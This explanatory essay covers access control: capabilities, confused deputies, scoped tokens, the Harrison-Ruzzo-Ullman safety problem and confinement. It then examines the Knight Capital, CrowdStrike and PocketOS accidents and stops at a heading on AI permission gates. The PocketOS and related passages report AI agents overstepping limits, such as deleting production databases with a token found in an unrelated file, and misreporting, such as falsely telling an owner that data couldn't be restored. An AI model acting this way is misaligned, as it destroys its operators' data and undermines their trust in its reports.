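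Hardy's solution was to use capabilities. The company gives the compiler a capability for STAT to record statistics, and the customer gives it a capability for the debugging file to write debugging output. A customer who has no capability for BILL can't pass one to the compiler, and typing the file's name has no effect. Hardy had a commercial interest in this solution because he worked for Key Logic, which made a capability-based operating system called KeyKOS, but his diagnosis of the accident doesn't depend on adopting that system.

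### Two ways to copy a menu

Miller and Shapiro found the same contrast in two ordinary Unix commands. Suppose the manager wants to copy her menu. She can type

`cp menu.txt old-menu.txt`

or

`cat < menu.txt > old-menu.txt`

and get the same result.

In the `cp` version, the shell (the program that reads her typing) passes `cp` two pieces of text, "menu.txt" and "old-menu.txt". `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Since she might have typed any names, `cp` needs permission to read and write every file that she can. Even under strict least privilege, it would still have access to her tax return.

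In the `cat` version, the shell opens both files and then passes `cat` two file descriptors, one for reading and one for writing. `cat` never receives the files' names and doesn't need them, since the two descriptors provide all the access the job requires. If `cat` had no other access, the worst a bug in it could do to her files would be to spoil the copy.

On today's systems `cat` still runs with all of the manager's rights, so the example shows only which rights it could do without. Miller and Shapiro find it ironic that operating systems include both methods but only the riskier one is described as their access control.

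The owner of a file can take back access after sharing it. Miller and colleagues describe a method from 1974 in response to an old objection that capabilities can't be revoked. The owner hands over a go-between that forwards requests to the file, and can later switch the go-between off. They also concede that no security model can stop people from writing bad programs. A program that holds many capabilities and tries each one until a request succeeds can repeat the Tymshare mistake.

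The method doesn't protect the manager from choosing the wrong file either. If she types the name of her tax return instead of `old-menu.txt`, the shell will open that file for writing and erase its contents before `cat` copies anything.

### Sandboxes and tokens

A sandbox gives a program its own row in the matrix, with far fewer permissions than its user's row. On Linux, the software that launches the program usually sets up the sandbox first. It can give the program a private view of the file system that omits most of the user's files, block all or some network connections, and give the kernel a list of system calls to refuse. The kernel applies these limits to the program and anything it starts, and the program can't remove them itself. Android achieves a similar effect with an older mechanism, user accounts. Each app gets its own account, so apps have no more right to each other's private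 files than different users would.

Sandboxes work well with the `cat` method. A web page cannot look through the visitor's disk, so when it asks for a photograph, the browser shows the visitor a list of files and gives the page only the picture they pick. Solitaire could load and save its games in the same way. The tax program is harder to confine, because it cannot do its job unless the sandbox lets it change the tax return. Most sandboxes also rely on the same kernel as everything else, so a flaw in the kernel can let a program escape them too.

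A kernel can't protect files on somebody else's computer. The manager's mail is on Google's servers, so those servers check the token that her email assistant attaches to each request. They refuse the request if the token has expired, she has cancelled it, or its permissions don't include that operation. A token limited like this is called a scoped credential, and its scope is in effect the assistant's row for her account.

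Some credentials carry the permission inside them. Miller and colleagues compare one such scheme, SPKI, to a set of keys. Its credential is a certificate that names a resource and a kind of access and bears a digital signature. Altering the certificate invalidates the signature, but whoever holds the certificate can give a copy to anybody. A token can also be copied, because it is a string of characters, whereas a file descriptor is useless outside the program that received it. Services reduce the damage from leaked tokens by limiting what each token permits and having it expire soon.

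A program with a narrow token can still be a confused deputy. The café's assistant uses the manager's permission to send mail, but it also reads requests from other people. Suppose the dairy writes, "Please let everyone know we're closed on Monday," meaning everyone in the kitchen. If the assistant writes to all nine hundred customers, it is using the manager's permission to act on the dairy's request, and Google can't tell from the token whose request it was.

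### What the check leaves out

An ordinary permission check depends on who is asking, which object the request is for, and which operation it would perform. When the tax program saves a return, the kernel checks that descriptor 3 is open for writing and stores whatever bytes it receives, even if the income figure is missing a zero. It also doesn't track the information afterwards, so the backup program can copy the return to a disk that other people read.

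On most laptops, the "who" in a permission check is an account, so the check can't distinguish the manager from a program she started and forgot about. Anderson's reference monitor relied on something else to identify the user correctly.

Designers can add other conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss a file that opens only between nine and four on weekdays, and another that nobody can change unless two users agree. Lampson asked his readers to write a grading program that gives each student's program at most three tries at an answer. Software can enforce any such rule if somebody thinks of it beforehand and the computer has the facts the rule depends on.

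Whether an action is wise often depends on facts that the computer doesn't have. A limit of twenty recipients per message would have kept the dairy's news from nine hundred customers, but it would also have delayed a warning that the café had served them bad oysters.

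## Can everything a program might affect be worked out in advance?

A permission check deals with one request at a time. To know what a program could eventually cause, someone would have to consider every request it might make and everything other programs and people might do as a result.

In Miller and Shapiro's example of Alice and Bob, anyone with the access matrix can look up whether Bob has permission to read Alice's file now, because that depends only on the current arrangement of permissions. Whether he will ever get permission is harder to work out, because it also depends on what the programs that could give it to him do. His authority depends on even more, because Alice might send him copies of the file even if he never gets permission to read it.

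Alan Karp gave an example in Nicol's *Permity* (2026), a mailing-list discussion of the two terms. Only the administrator and the web server may read the file that holds a site's home page, so someone who looked only at permissions might think it a good place to keep secrets. But the web server sends the file's contents to anyone who visits. Karp also pointed out that a program's authority can change while its permissions stay the same, because something it calls starts to behave differently. If the dairy starts letting software act on the café's emails before anybody reads them, the café's assistant gains authority without anyone at the café changing a setting.

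### No or maybe

Nobody can predict all of that behaviour, but we can work out a limit on it. Miller and Shapiro get the loosest limit by assuming that every program might do anything it is permitted to do. In their model, a program can affect another only by sending a message along a link it already has, and two groups of programs with no link between them can never acquire one. If no chain of links connects Bob to the file, he can't read it, whatever anyone's code does. If there is a chain, he might be able to read it, but the programs along the chain might never pass anything on.

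This kind of analysis can therefore reliably rule out an effect or leave it possible, but it can never confirm that a program could cause it. Mark Miller complained in Nicol's discussion that even specialists confuse authority with reachability. Reachability is only an upper limit on a program's authority.

Knowing how some of the programs behave can tighten the limit. In one of Miller and Shapiro's examples, Cassie wants a program called Q to send numbers to a program called Bond and get nothing back. She connects them through a small go-between, which accepts integers from Q and shows Bond the latest one. Judging by the links alone, the go-between might pass on anything, including Q's permissions. But its code is only a few lines long, and anyone who reads it can see that it passes only integers, and only from Q to Bond. Miller and Shapiro would use the links alone for programs that might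 be hostile, and take behaviour into account for programs they have good reason to think they understand.

A list of permissions can mislead even when everyone is careful. In 1984 two researchers proposed giving security officers a list of everyone with access to a compromised file. Miller and Shapiro observe that this list would leave out anyone who reached the file through a go-between, which a cautious owner would have used.

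### The safety problem

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) asked in *Protection in Operating Systems* whether an algorithm could always determine exactly where a permission might end up. They extended the access matrix with commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present and then carries out a fixed list of operations, each of which enters or deletes a right, or creates or destroys a program or file. For example, a command for sharing might check that the manager owns a file and then enter "read" in her accountant's cell for it.

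Given a starting matrix and a set of commands, the safety problem is to decide whether any sequence of those commands could enter a particular right *r* in a cell that didn't have it. If none could, the system is safe for *r*. This is a narrow sense of "safe", since a program can do a lot of harm with rights it has had from the start.

Harrison and colleagues advised removing trustworthy users from the access matrix before asking whether a system is safe. An owner can always give others access to her own file, so if she is left in, the answer will be "unsafe" every time.

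No algorithm can solve the problem for every system. The proof uses permissions to build a Turing machine, a simple imaginary computer with a tape of cells, each holding one symbol, and a head that reads one cell at a time. For each combination of symbol and internal state, a table of rules specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary Turing machine will ever reach its final state.

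Suppose the tape holds the symbols W, X, Y and Z, and the machine is in state *q* with its head on the second cell. Harrison and colleagues represent each cell of the tape by a program, which holds rights to itself and to its neighbour:

| | *s*₁ | *s*₂ | *s*₃ | *s*₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *s*₁ | W | own | | |
| *s*₂ | | X, *q* | own | |
| *s*₃ | | | Y | own |
| *s*₄ | | | | Z, end |

The machine's symbols and states are names of rights. The right "own" keeps the cells in order, and "end" marks the last one. Suppose a rule of the machine is "in state *q*, reading X, write Y, move left and enter state *p*". The matching command checks that one program owns a second, and that the second holds *q* and X. It then replaces *q* and X with Y and gives *p* to the first program, reproducing the machine's move on the tape. When the machine runs off the end of the tape, another command creates a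 new program to serve as a blank cell.

The matrix therefore goes through the same steps as the machine, and the right that stands for the final state appears in it if and only if the machine reaches that state. An algorithm that solved the safety problem for every system could also tell whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which is impossible. Harrison and colleagues also built a set of commands from a Turing machine that can imitate all the others, and showed that no algorithm can solve the safety problem for every starting matrix under those commands.

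### What can still be decided

This result doesn't settle the question of this section. According to Miller and Shapiro, it shows that it is possible, "indeed, depressingly easy", to design rules for which nobody can calculate where permissions might go. They warn that readers often take it to mean that nobody can ever calculate this, and they cite three protection systems for which researchers had proved that it can be done.

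Harrison and colleagues compared their result to one about grammars. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but the designer of a programming language can still prove that its grammar isn't.

They also found a case that an algorithm can decide, in which every command performs a single operation. A command of this kind cannot create a program and give it rights in the same step, which makes it impossible to extend the tape. The shortest route to a leak then has at most

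*g*(|*S*| + 1)(|*O*| + 1) + 1

steps, where *g* is the number of different rights, |*S*| the number of programs, and |*O*| the number of objects, with programs counting as objects too. The argument is that every useful step must enter a right in a cell that lacks it, and there are only so many cells to fill. For the three programs and four other objects on the manager's laptop, with rights to read, write and print, the limit is 97 steps. Real systems are rarely this simple, however. Even creating a file on Unix takes two operations, one to make the file and one to record its owner.

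The proof of this limit contained a mistake, which several textbooks repeated. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, point out that the proof ignores commands that delete things. For example, a system might have one program, which holds the right *r* to itself, and two commands, one that deletes *r* and one that enters it. The shortest leak is to delete *r* and enter it again. Without the deletion, *r* never enters a cell that lacked it, so there is no leak. Tripunitara and Li repaired the proof with a slightly higher limit.

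Tripunitara and Li found another error in a method for checking whether a right could leak to one particular object. The method fails if, for example, the object doesn't exist yet, or if somebody deletes it and creates it again, as often happens to configuration files. They proved that this narrower question is undecidable too. They also suspect that Harrison and colleagues meant to ask whether a right could turn up in a cell that lacked it *at the start*. On that reading, the original proof about single operations works, and the general problem is still undecidable.

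If no command can create anything, the system's size is limited and an algorithm can in principle always find the answer, but the time it needs would probably grow exponentially with the size of the matrix.

Restricting the rules works much better. Researchers developed the take-grant model in response to the undecidability result (Snyder, 1980, *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*). The model has four rules. A user with the "take" right over something can copy any right that thing holds, and a user with the "grant" right over something can give it any right the user holds. Users can also create new objects and remove their own rights.

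Suppose Abel can copy any right Baker holds, such as the right to read a file. If they cooperate, Baker can also get Abel's rights. Baker creates a new object and has full rights over it. Abel copies Baker's right to grant things to that object, then uses it to give the object his own right to read a file. Baker then copies that right from the object. This route is easy to miss in the original permissions, but an algorithm can tell whether a given user could ever get a given right to a given object. Its running time is proportional to the size of the system, even though users can create as many new objects as they like.

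### Copies

A user who can't get permission to read a file may still be able to get its contents. Bishop and Snyder (1979) extended the take-grant model to cover this in *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System*. They distinguish *de jure* acquisition, in which a user reads information by using a right to it, from *de facto* acquisition, in which a user gets the information, usually with somebody's help, and may never have a right to the original.

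In the paper's example, Baker and Charlie share a mailbox file. Charlie copies a private file into it, and Baker reads the copy. The copy might be incomplete or out of date, so reading it is not quite as good as having permission to read the original. If Abel has the "take" right over Baker, he can take Baker's right to read the mailbox and see the copy, which Charlie may have meant only for Baker. Charlie's ordinary use of the mailbox would then have disclosed his private file to a stranger.

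Bishop and Snyder proved that an algorithm can also test, in linear time, whether a given user could get the contents of a given file in this way. Sometimes the user could not, for instance when two files in a row block the flow of information because nobody is between them to copy it from one to the other.

### Confinement

Another approach is to prevent information from spreading. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure that it doesn't pass the data to anyone else. He noted that a program that does its job badly leaves evidence in its wrong answers, but one that leaks data usually leaves none.

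Lampson's rule is that any program a confined program calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. Forbidding the confined program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but that is impractical because even ordinary work requires calls to the operating system.

A program can still leak information through storage that others can read, or through an output it is supposed to produce, such as its bill. It can also use a covert channel, a side effect that nobody intended to carry information, such as how busy the program makes the computer. Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find every such channel in even a moderately complex system. He suggested that a customer who could tolerate some leakage might settle for limiting the amount.

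Covert channels matter much less for accidents than for espionage, because a program with an ordinary bug is unlikely to send a meaningful message by varying how hard it works. The rule about calls matters a great deal, because under it, confining the café's assistant would require confining everybody who acts on its messages. Confinement was also never meant to restrict the customer, who can do as she likes with the answer.

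### Six nodes

Suppose the café's assistant now has a tool that sends messages only to the bookkeeper's address. The bookkeeper may pay invoices from the café's bank account and post on its public page. The dairy receives payments from the account and follows the page. Some customers also follow the page but receive no payments. The resulting graph has six nodes and six links.

| From | To | How |
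|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Bookkeeper | writes to him |
| Bookkeeper | Bank account | pays invoices |
| Bookkeeper | Public page | posts |
| Bank account | Dairy | sends payments |
| Public page | Dairy | shows posts |
| Public page | Customers | shows posts |

The assistant has permission to affect one node:

*P* = {bookkeeper}

To find the upper limit on its authority, start with *P* and keep adding whatever the nodes already in the set can affect:

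*R*₁ = {bookkeeper}
*R*₂ = *R*₁ ∪ {bank account, public page}
*R*₃ = *R*₂ ∪ {dairy, customers}

Another round adds no more nodes, so the assistant could affect at most the other five. Miller and Shapiro say it is unclear whether "least privilege" means least permission or least authority, and that the difference is enormous. The assistant could hardly have fewer permissions and still send mail, but its messages might affect everyone in the example.

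Removing one link can do less than it seems to, as the same calculation shows.

| Link removed | What the assistant might still affect |
|---|---|
| Bookkeeper to bank account | Bookkeeper, public page, dairy, customers |
| Bookkeeper to public page | Bookkeeper, bank account, dairy |
| Assistant to bookkeeper | Nothing |

If the bookkeeper loses the power to pay invoices, the assistant can no longer cause a wrong payment. It can still affect the dairy, because the bookkeeper might post that the café is closed on Friday and the dairy might then cancel its delivery. Only removing the first link reduces the limit to nothing, and then the assistant is of little use.

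The example is also far too small. The bookkeeper can telephone the landlord, complain to the local paper or resign, and no computer records his permission to do any of these. Once a person reads a program's output, a cautious upper limit on the program's authority has to include whatever that person may do, and then whatever the people he deals with may do. Within a few steps it covers most of the town.

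This weakens the argument that a program can't cause an upheaval because its permissions are short and specific. Even if the permissions are as short as they look, they rule out only what the program might do directly. The assistant can't delete the mail archive if it has no permission to, but it might write something that leads the manager to delete it. The result also gives little support to the view that a program could cause an upheaval. Nearly every effect would count as possible for a parish newsletter too, and this doesn't show which effects are likely.

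### What people pass on

One objection is that people don't automatically act on what they are told. If the assistant tells the bookkeeper to pay the dairy £4,000 and the usual bill is £400, he will probably look for the invoice. Bishop and Snyder had a similar reservation about their own model, which assumed that everybody cooperates perfectly in passing information along. They called this assumption prudent but perhaps not very realistic.

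In Miller and Shapiro's terms, the reply is that behaviour tightens the limit. If the bookkeeper pays only for milk with a signed delivery note, no message from the assistant can make him pay for milk that never came. This is right, but the limit is only as reliable as what somebody knows about the bookkeeper. Cassie could read her go-between's code, but a bookkeeper has none, and he may not check delivery notes on a busy last Friday of the month. The bank can make his behaviour more predictable by refusing any payment over £1,000 until a second person approves it, because that rule applies however busy he is.

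Bishop and Snyder suggested counting how many people would have to cooperate in a transfer, because a large group is harder to enlist than a small one. Snyder worked out how to find the smallest number needed. He called these people conspirators, a term that fits theft better than accidents, because people can pass on an honest mistake without being recruited. Charlie cooperated with Abel without knowing that Abel existed, and a bookkeeper can pass on a mistake by paying a plausible invoice as part of his normal work.

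Counting people still helps, if each of them might catch the mistake. Suppose a mistaken message has to get past *k* people in a row, each of whom lets it through with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of *n* such messages gets all the way is

1 − (1 − *p*ᵏ)ⁿ

If each person misses one mistake in ten, a mistaken message has a 10 per cent chance of getting past one person and a 0.1 per cent chance of getting past three. That is a strong filter for one café, but with a thousand mistaken messages, the chance that at least one gets past all three people is about 63 per cent.

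We have to measure *p* by watching people, because we can't work it out from the permissions. As with two keys for one lock, the protection also depends on people making mistakes independently. If the second and third people approve a payment because the first one did, about a hundred of the thousand mistakes will get through.

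## What damage has software done with only the access it was given?

We have to look at accidents to learn how much harm programs have done within their permissions, because a list of permissions shows only what a program might do directly. Three of the best documented accidents involve a stockbroker's trading program, a security product, and an AI agent that writes code.

### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, SMARS, split up customers' orders and sent the pieces to the exchanges. On 1 August 2012, SMARS lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes by sending orders of a kind it was allowed to send. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these markets, described the accident in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight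 accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

The accident began with a feature called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more orders once it had traded all the shares a customer wanted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. This made no difference for seven years because nothing switched Power Peg on.

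In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange scheme for small investors. The code reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order, that had once activated Power Peg. This was safe only if Knight deleted Power Peg from every server. Its technicians began installing the new code on 27 July, but one of them missed the last of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

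At about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system at Knight began sending staff emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of them before the market opened at 9:30. Knight hadn't designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had its counter, so it kept buying and selling shares for orders it had already filled. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the orders were complete, but that information never reached SMARS.

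Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the program was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. That left the old code on those servers, so the flag started Power Peg there as well.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, SMARS had made more than 4 million trades, about 1,500 a second, while trying to fill 212 small customer orders. (The figure is 4 million orders in the SEC's press release, but the legal order counts completed trades.) Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half of the trading, so some other investors got worse prices than they would have otherwise, and some got better ones.

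Knight broke securities rules that morning. For example, many of its orders were short sales, which are sales of borrowed shares, and Knight hadn't marked them as short or arranged to borrow the shares. The exchanges' computers carried out the orders anyway. A program can stay within the permissions that other computers enforce while its owner breaks the law.

Knight had changed the program on seven of the servers, and those worked. The eighth was running its old code, and only its input had changed, because orders now arrived with the flag set. Mueller's remedy for a machine that does something wrong is to reprogram it, but when Knight's staff did that, they made the accident worse. Wiener had warned in 1960 that a switch is little use to people who don't know when to use it. Knight's staff could have disconnected SMARS from the exchanges at any time, but the firm had no procedure to guide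 them in such an emergency.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a security program that organisations install on their computers to detect attacks. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel and loads early in startup so that it can watch other programs start and see which files they change. Few programs on a computer have more power, but customers accept this because a security product with ordinary permissions would miss a good deal.

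CrowdStrike updates Falcon in two ways. It releases new versions of the code from time to time, and between releases it sends small files that list patterns of suspicious behaviour for the existing code to look for. The company describes these files as configuration data, "not code or a kernel driver".

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the accident to a version of the code released in February 2024. That version introduced a type of pattern with 21 fields, but another part of Falcon provided only 20 values to compare with them. The company's tests didn't reveal the mismatch, partly because the test patterns had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so Falcon never needed to look up the missing value. Four patterns that CrowdStrike sent to customers in March and April also had a wildcard in that field, so they caused no trouble.

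According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released two more patterns at 04:09 UTC on Friday 19 July. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field. A checking program had approved it because that program was also built to handle 21 values. On each computer that received the file, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20 and reached memory it couldn't use. An error like this in an ordinary program usually crashes only that program, but this one happened in the kernel, so it crashed Windows.

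CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. This protected computers that came online later but didn't fix those that had already crashed, and Microsoft published instructions for repairing them by hand. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than one per cent of the total.

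Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over several days. Fortune (2024) reported that the airline expected to lose $380 million in revenue and spend $170 million on passengers' expenses and its crews. The insurer Parametrix made an early estimate that Fortune 500 companies, the largest in the United States by revenue, lost $5.4 billion, according to Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024). The estimate excludes smaller companies, hospitals outside the list and everyone abroad.

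The flawed code in Falcon had been available to customers since February, and it ran without trouble until 19 July, when a data file made it do something it had never done before. Knight had an earlier, smaller accident with data in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data from a weekend drill after the market opened on Monday. That mistake cost nearly $7.5 million.

A file that tells a program what to look for is arguably itself a small program, and CrowdStrike had a reason to insist on the word "data", since it had promised customers control over when they installed new code. Whether or not the distinction was a good one, it affected how CrowdStrike released updates. The company released code in stages, first to its own staff, then to early adopters and then to everybody else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. It had no such stages for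 data files. People who believe that a program is safe until someone changes its code are likely to check changes to its data less carefully, and CrowdStrike did check them less carefully.

### PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company that makes software car rental firms use to handle bookings, take payments and track vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, Cursor, an AI coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database, the one its customers were using. The founder, Jer Crane, published his account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its side in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*.

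The agent was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, a unit of storage much like a disk. To do this, it needed a token that Railway would accept, and it found one in a file unrelated to the job.

Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains, the addresses people use to reach a site, but it allowed any action in the company's Railway account, including deleting volumes. The agent sent a single request, and Railway's servers deleted the production volume immediately. It all took nine seconds, and the backups that PocketOS could see were lost too because they were on the same volume.

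Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes. More than 30 hours later, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. Meanwhile, people arrived on Saturday morning to collect rental cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping his customers reconstruct newer bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

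Railway eventually recovered the database from disaster backups it kept elsewhere. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup’s Entire Database in 9 Seconds* dates the recovery to Sunday evening but says a three-month gap remained. Abdelwahab writes that the customer got all its data back, and 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* credits both companies with the news of the recovery. The gap was real when Crane first wrote, so The Deep Dive may have repeated it from his post.

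Press accounts also differ about the cause. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent had received access to Railway and misread a command to "clean up unused resources". Crane says nobody had given the agent that token or asked it to delete anything. Railway also says nobody told the agent to delete a database.

When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and it listed the rules it had violated, including one against running destructive commands without an explicit request. Crane calls this reply a confession, but it is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a language model produces an explanation the same way it produces any other text, and the explanation may not describe what led to the deletion. But Crane confirms that PocketOS had given the agent safety rules, so the accident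 shows that written rules can fail when nothing else enforces them.

### The token in the wrong file

It is debatable whether this agent stayed within its permissions. By Railway's records, it did, because Railway's servers let anyone with this token delete any volume in the account. Abdelwahab writes that the servers treated the request like one from any other script. The agent could also read the file that contained the token, and no computer refused it anything. But it had found the token rather than been given it to use.

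The agent went far beyond what PocketOS meant to permit. Crane had made the token for managing domains and hadn't meant the agent to use it. The fact that the token worked didn't make using it permissible, just as borrowing a colleague's keys doesn't entitle an employee to empty the storeroom they open.

Someone who thinks that software is harmless within its *intended* permissions can therefore set PocketOS aside. But then the argument applies only to systems that can't exceed what their owners intended, and Crane didn't know that his could. He writes that he would never have stored the token had he known what it could do. Knight and CrowdStrike can't be set aside in the same way, because Knight built SMARS to send orders, and CrowdStrike's customers deliberately installed a product that runs in the kernel.

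Credentials that an agent can find in files also make it much harder to list the agent's permissions in advance. This agent had permission to read the file containing the token, so its authority already included deleting the database at Railway. A list made before it opened the file might have missed this, because the agent didn't have the token yet. To notice it beforehand, someone would have had to search every file the agent could open and check what each credential in those files allowed.

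The companies disagreed about who should have prevented this. Crane wrote that every Railway token in effect carried full power. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but admitted that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF, a website about programming blunders, criticized both Railway's tokens and PocketOS's decision to keep one with its code. All three agreed that the token could do far more than manage domains.

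### Other deletions

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) compares PocketOS with two earlier cases. In July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted an app's production database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. It then falsely told the app's owner that he couldn't restore the data. In February 2026, an agent was moving DataTalks.Club's systems to new infrastructure when it ran a command that deletes everything listed in a certain file. The file was out of date, and the command deleted the production database and its automatic backups. The data came back a day later from a copy that Amazon's support staff held. In all three cases, the agent's instructions didn't stop it, and something it couldn't reach saved the data.

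Reports of similar accidents continued later in 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and erased a finished season that had taken months of work. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covers a case in which Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 of a developer's files in 103 seconds. Both outlets hedged their headlines, and neither case is as well documented as PocketOS, where the customer and the host each published an account.

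Software without an AI agent can also delete systems by accident. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of an Australian investment fund with $124 billion in assets, even though Google kept copies in more than one region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund’s infra* (2024) reports that the fund would have lost everything it stored there if it hadn't kept a backup with another company.

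*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) collected 547 confirmed failures of coding agents from problem reports on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The most serious ones happened during ordinary work, when nobody was misusing the agent. Agents typically failed because they misread their instructions, didn't know enough about the system they were working on, or put more weight on appearing to succeed than on doing the job correctly.

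*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 reports of damage to files, some of which were deliberate exploits. In 44 per cent, an agent wrote something it shouldn't have, such as a placeholder instead of real code. In 39 per cent it deleted files, and in 17 per cent it leaked secrets such as passwords or keys. The harm reached outside the agent's project in 42 per cent of the reports. In one, an agent that was supposed to fix a missing file removed the whole set of tools for building the program. Confining agents to their project folders would prevent many of these accidents but also a lot of normal work, because programs often need settings and shared components from elsewhere on the computer.

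*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) is broader in one respect, because it covers every kind of agent. It has 487 records from 2022 to 2026 and separates harm that somebody suffered from demonstrations that harm was possible. This distinction is useful because a researcher who shows that an agent could leak a company's email hasn't caused an accident. The registry's project page is on the website of Enkrypt AI, a company that sells AI security, so it isn't a fully disinterested source.

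We can't add these counts together, because the same incident may appear in more than one collection. We also can't use them to work out how often agents fail, because people rarely report the tasks that agents complete without trouble. But the counts do show that PocketOS was not an isolated case. Some of the reports about files describe agents that wiped entire drives or erased the folder holding all of a user's own files.

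### Why some accidents were larger

| | Knight Capital | CrowdStrike | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission | Send orders to the exchanges | Run in the Windows kernel | Do anything in a Railway account |
| Trigger | Customers' orders with a reused flag | A data file with a new pattern | A mismatched credential in a test system |
| Had anyone changed the program? | Yes on seven servers, but not on the one that failed first | No, only its data | No change reported |
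| Duration | About 45 minutes | 78 minutes until withdrawal | 9 seconds |
| Copies involved | One server, then others | 8.5 million computers | One agent |
| Loss | Over $460 million | An estimated $5.4 billion for Fortune 500 companies alone | About two days without the latest data |
| Could people undo it? | No, Knight took the loss on its trades | The crashes, but not the cancelled flights | Yes |

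The fastest of these accidents was also the smallest, so speed alone can't explain their size. Speed mattered most at Knight, where the damage grew for as long as the program ran. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up. The firm's unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of roughly $2.5 million per second. If they grew at a steady rate, they passed the limit within the first second. No software enforced the limit, so Knight relied on people watching a screen that didn't display it and fell behind when trading was heavy. Even an attentive person with a better screen would have needed a minute or two to react, and each minute cost the firm about $10 million on average.

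At PocketOS, a slower agent would have done the same damage unless somebody had been watching it, because the interface it used deleted the volume without any delay or request for confirmation. Anyone who deleted the same volume through Railway's website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

CrowdStrike had a checking program, but it also expected 21 values, so it shared the error it was meant to catch.

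The same lack of independence explains why CrowdStrike's accident was so much larger than the others. The 8.5 million computers that crashed had the same code and received the same file within 78 minutes, so a single error affected all of them. If 8.5 million people had each written their own security program, some of those programs would crash every day, but hardly anyone else would notice. The losses also depended on whose computers crashed, since the same number of crashes on home computers would have grounded very few planes. Less than 1 per cent of Windows computers were affected, and Microsoft attributed the wide effects to CrowdStrike's customers, many of which are large organisations that run critical services. A quarter of the Fortune 500 had disruptions, including every airline on the list.

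Whether the harm could be undone made less difference to how far it spread. If Railway had kept no other copies, PocketOS might have gone out of business and its customers would have had a miserable few months, but the accident wouldn't have reached many more people.

None of these accidents came close to a social revolution, even in the looser sense. Knight's parent company merged with another trading firm the following year, and the stock market kept operating. By 29 July, ten days after the crash, about 99 per cent of CrowdStrike's Windows sensors were online again, so nearly all the affected organisations were using the product again.

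This supports Mueller's view that people correct machines that go wrong. But these accidents were easy to recognise. Screens went blue, bookings vanished, and a broker accidentally bought billions of dollars of shares. Everyone involved wanted the problem to stop and knew roughly what normal looked like. People can take far longer to correct a mistake that looks like ordinary business. Some of the systems that governments used to score welfare claimants, for example, produced wrong results for years.

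## How do permission gates for AI agents work, and what do they stop?

When an AI agent deleted PocketOS's database, Railway's servers checked the agent's token and then carried out its request. A permission gate adds another check. The software around the model holds each proposed tool call until a fixed rule, another model or a person approves or blocks it.

Gates are fairly simple to build, but deciding what they should let through is hard when an agent chooses its operations as it works. Zhou and Zhang point out that different routes to the same goal need different permissions. An assistant writing a report from company records could process them on the company's own computer or send them to an outside service, but the second route needs permission to share the records as well as read them. Approvals can also go out of date. The café manager might approve a message to a supplier on Monday,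 then drop that supplier on Tuesday, before the assistant sends the message on Wednesday.

An agent also receives facts and instructions mixed together as text. The assistant can learn from the dairy's email that the dairy is closed on Monday, but the email can't give it permission to write to anybody.

A valid credential doesn't show that anybody wanted a particular request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that software should decide whether to allow each tool call, rather than deciding only once when it issues a credential.

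### One message and seven gates

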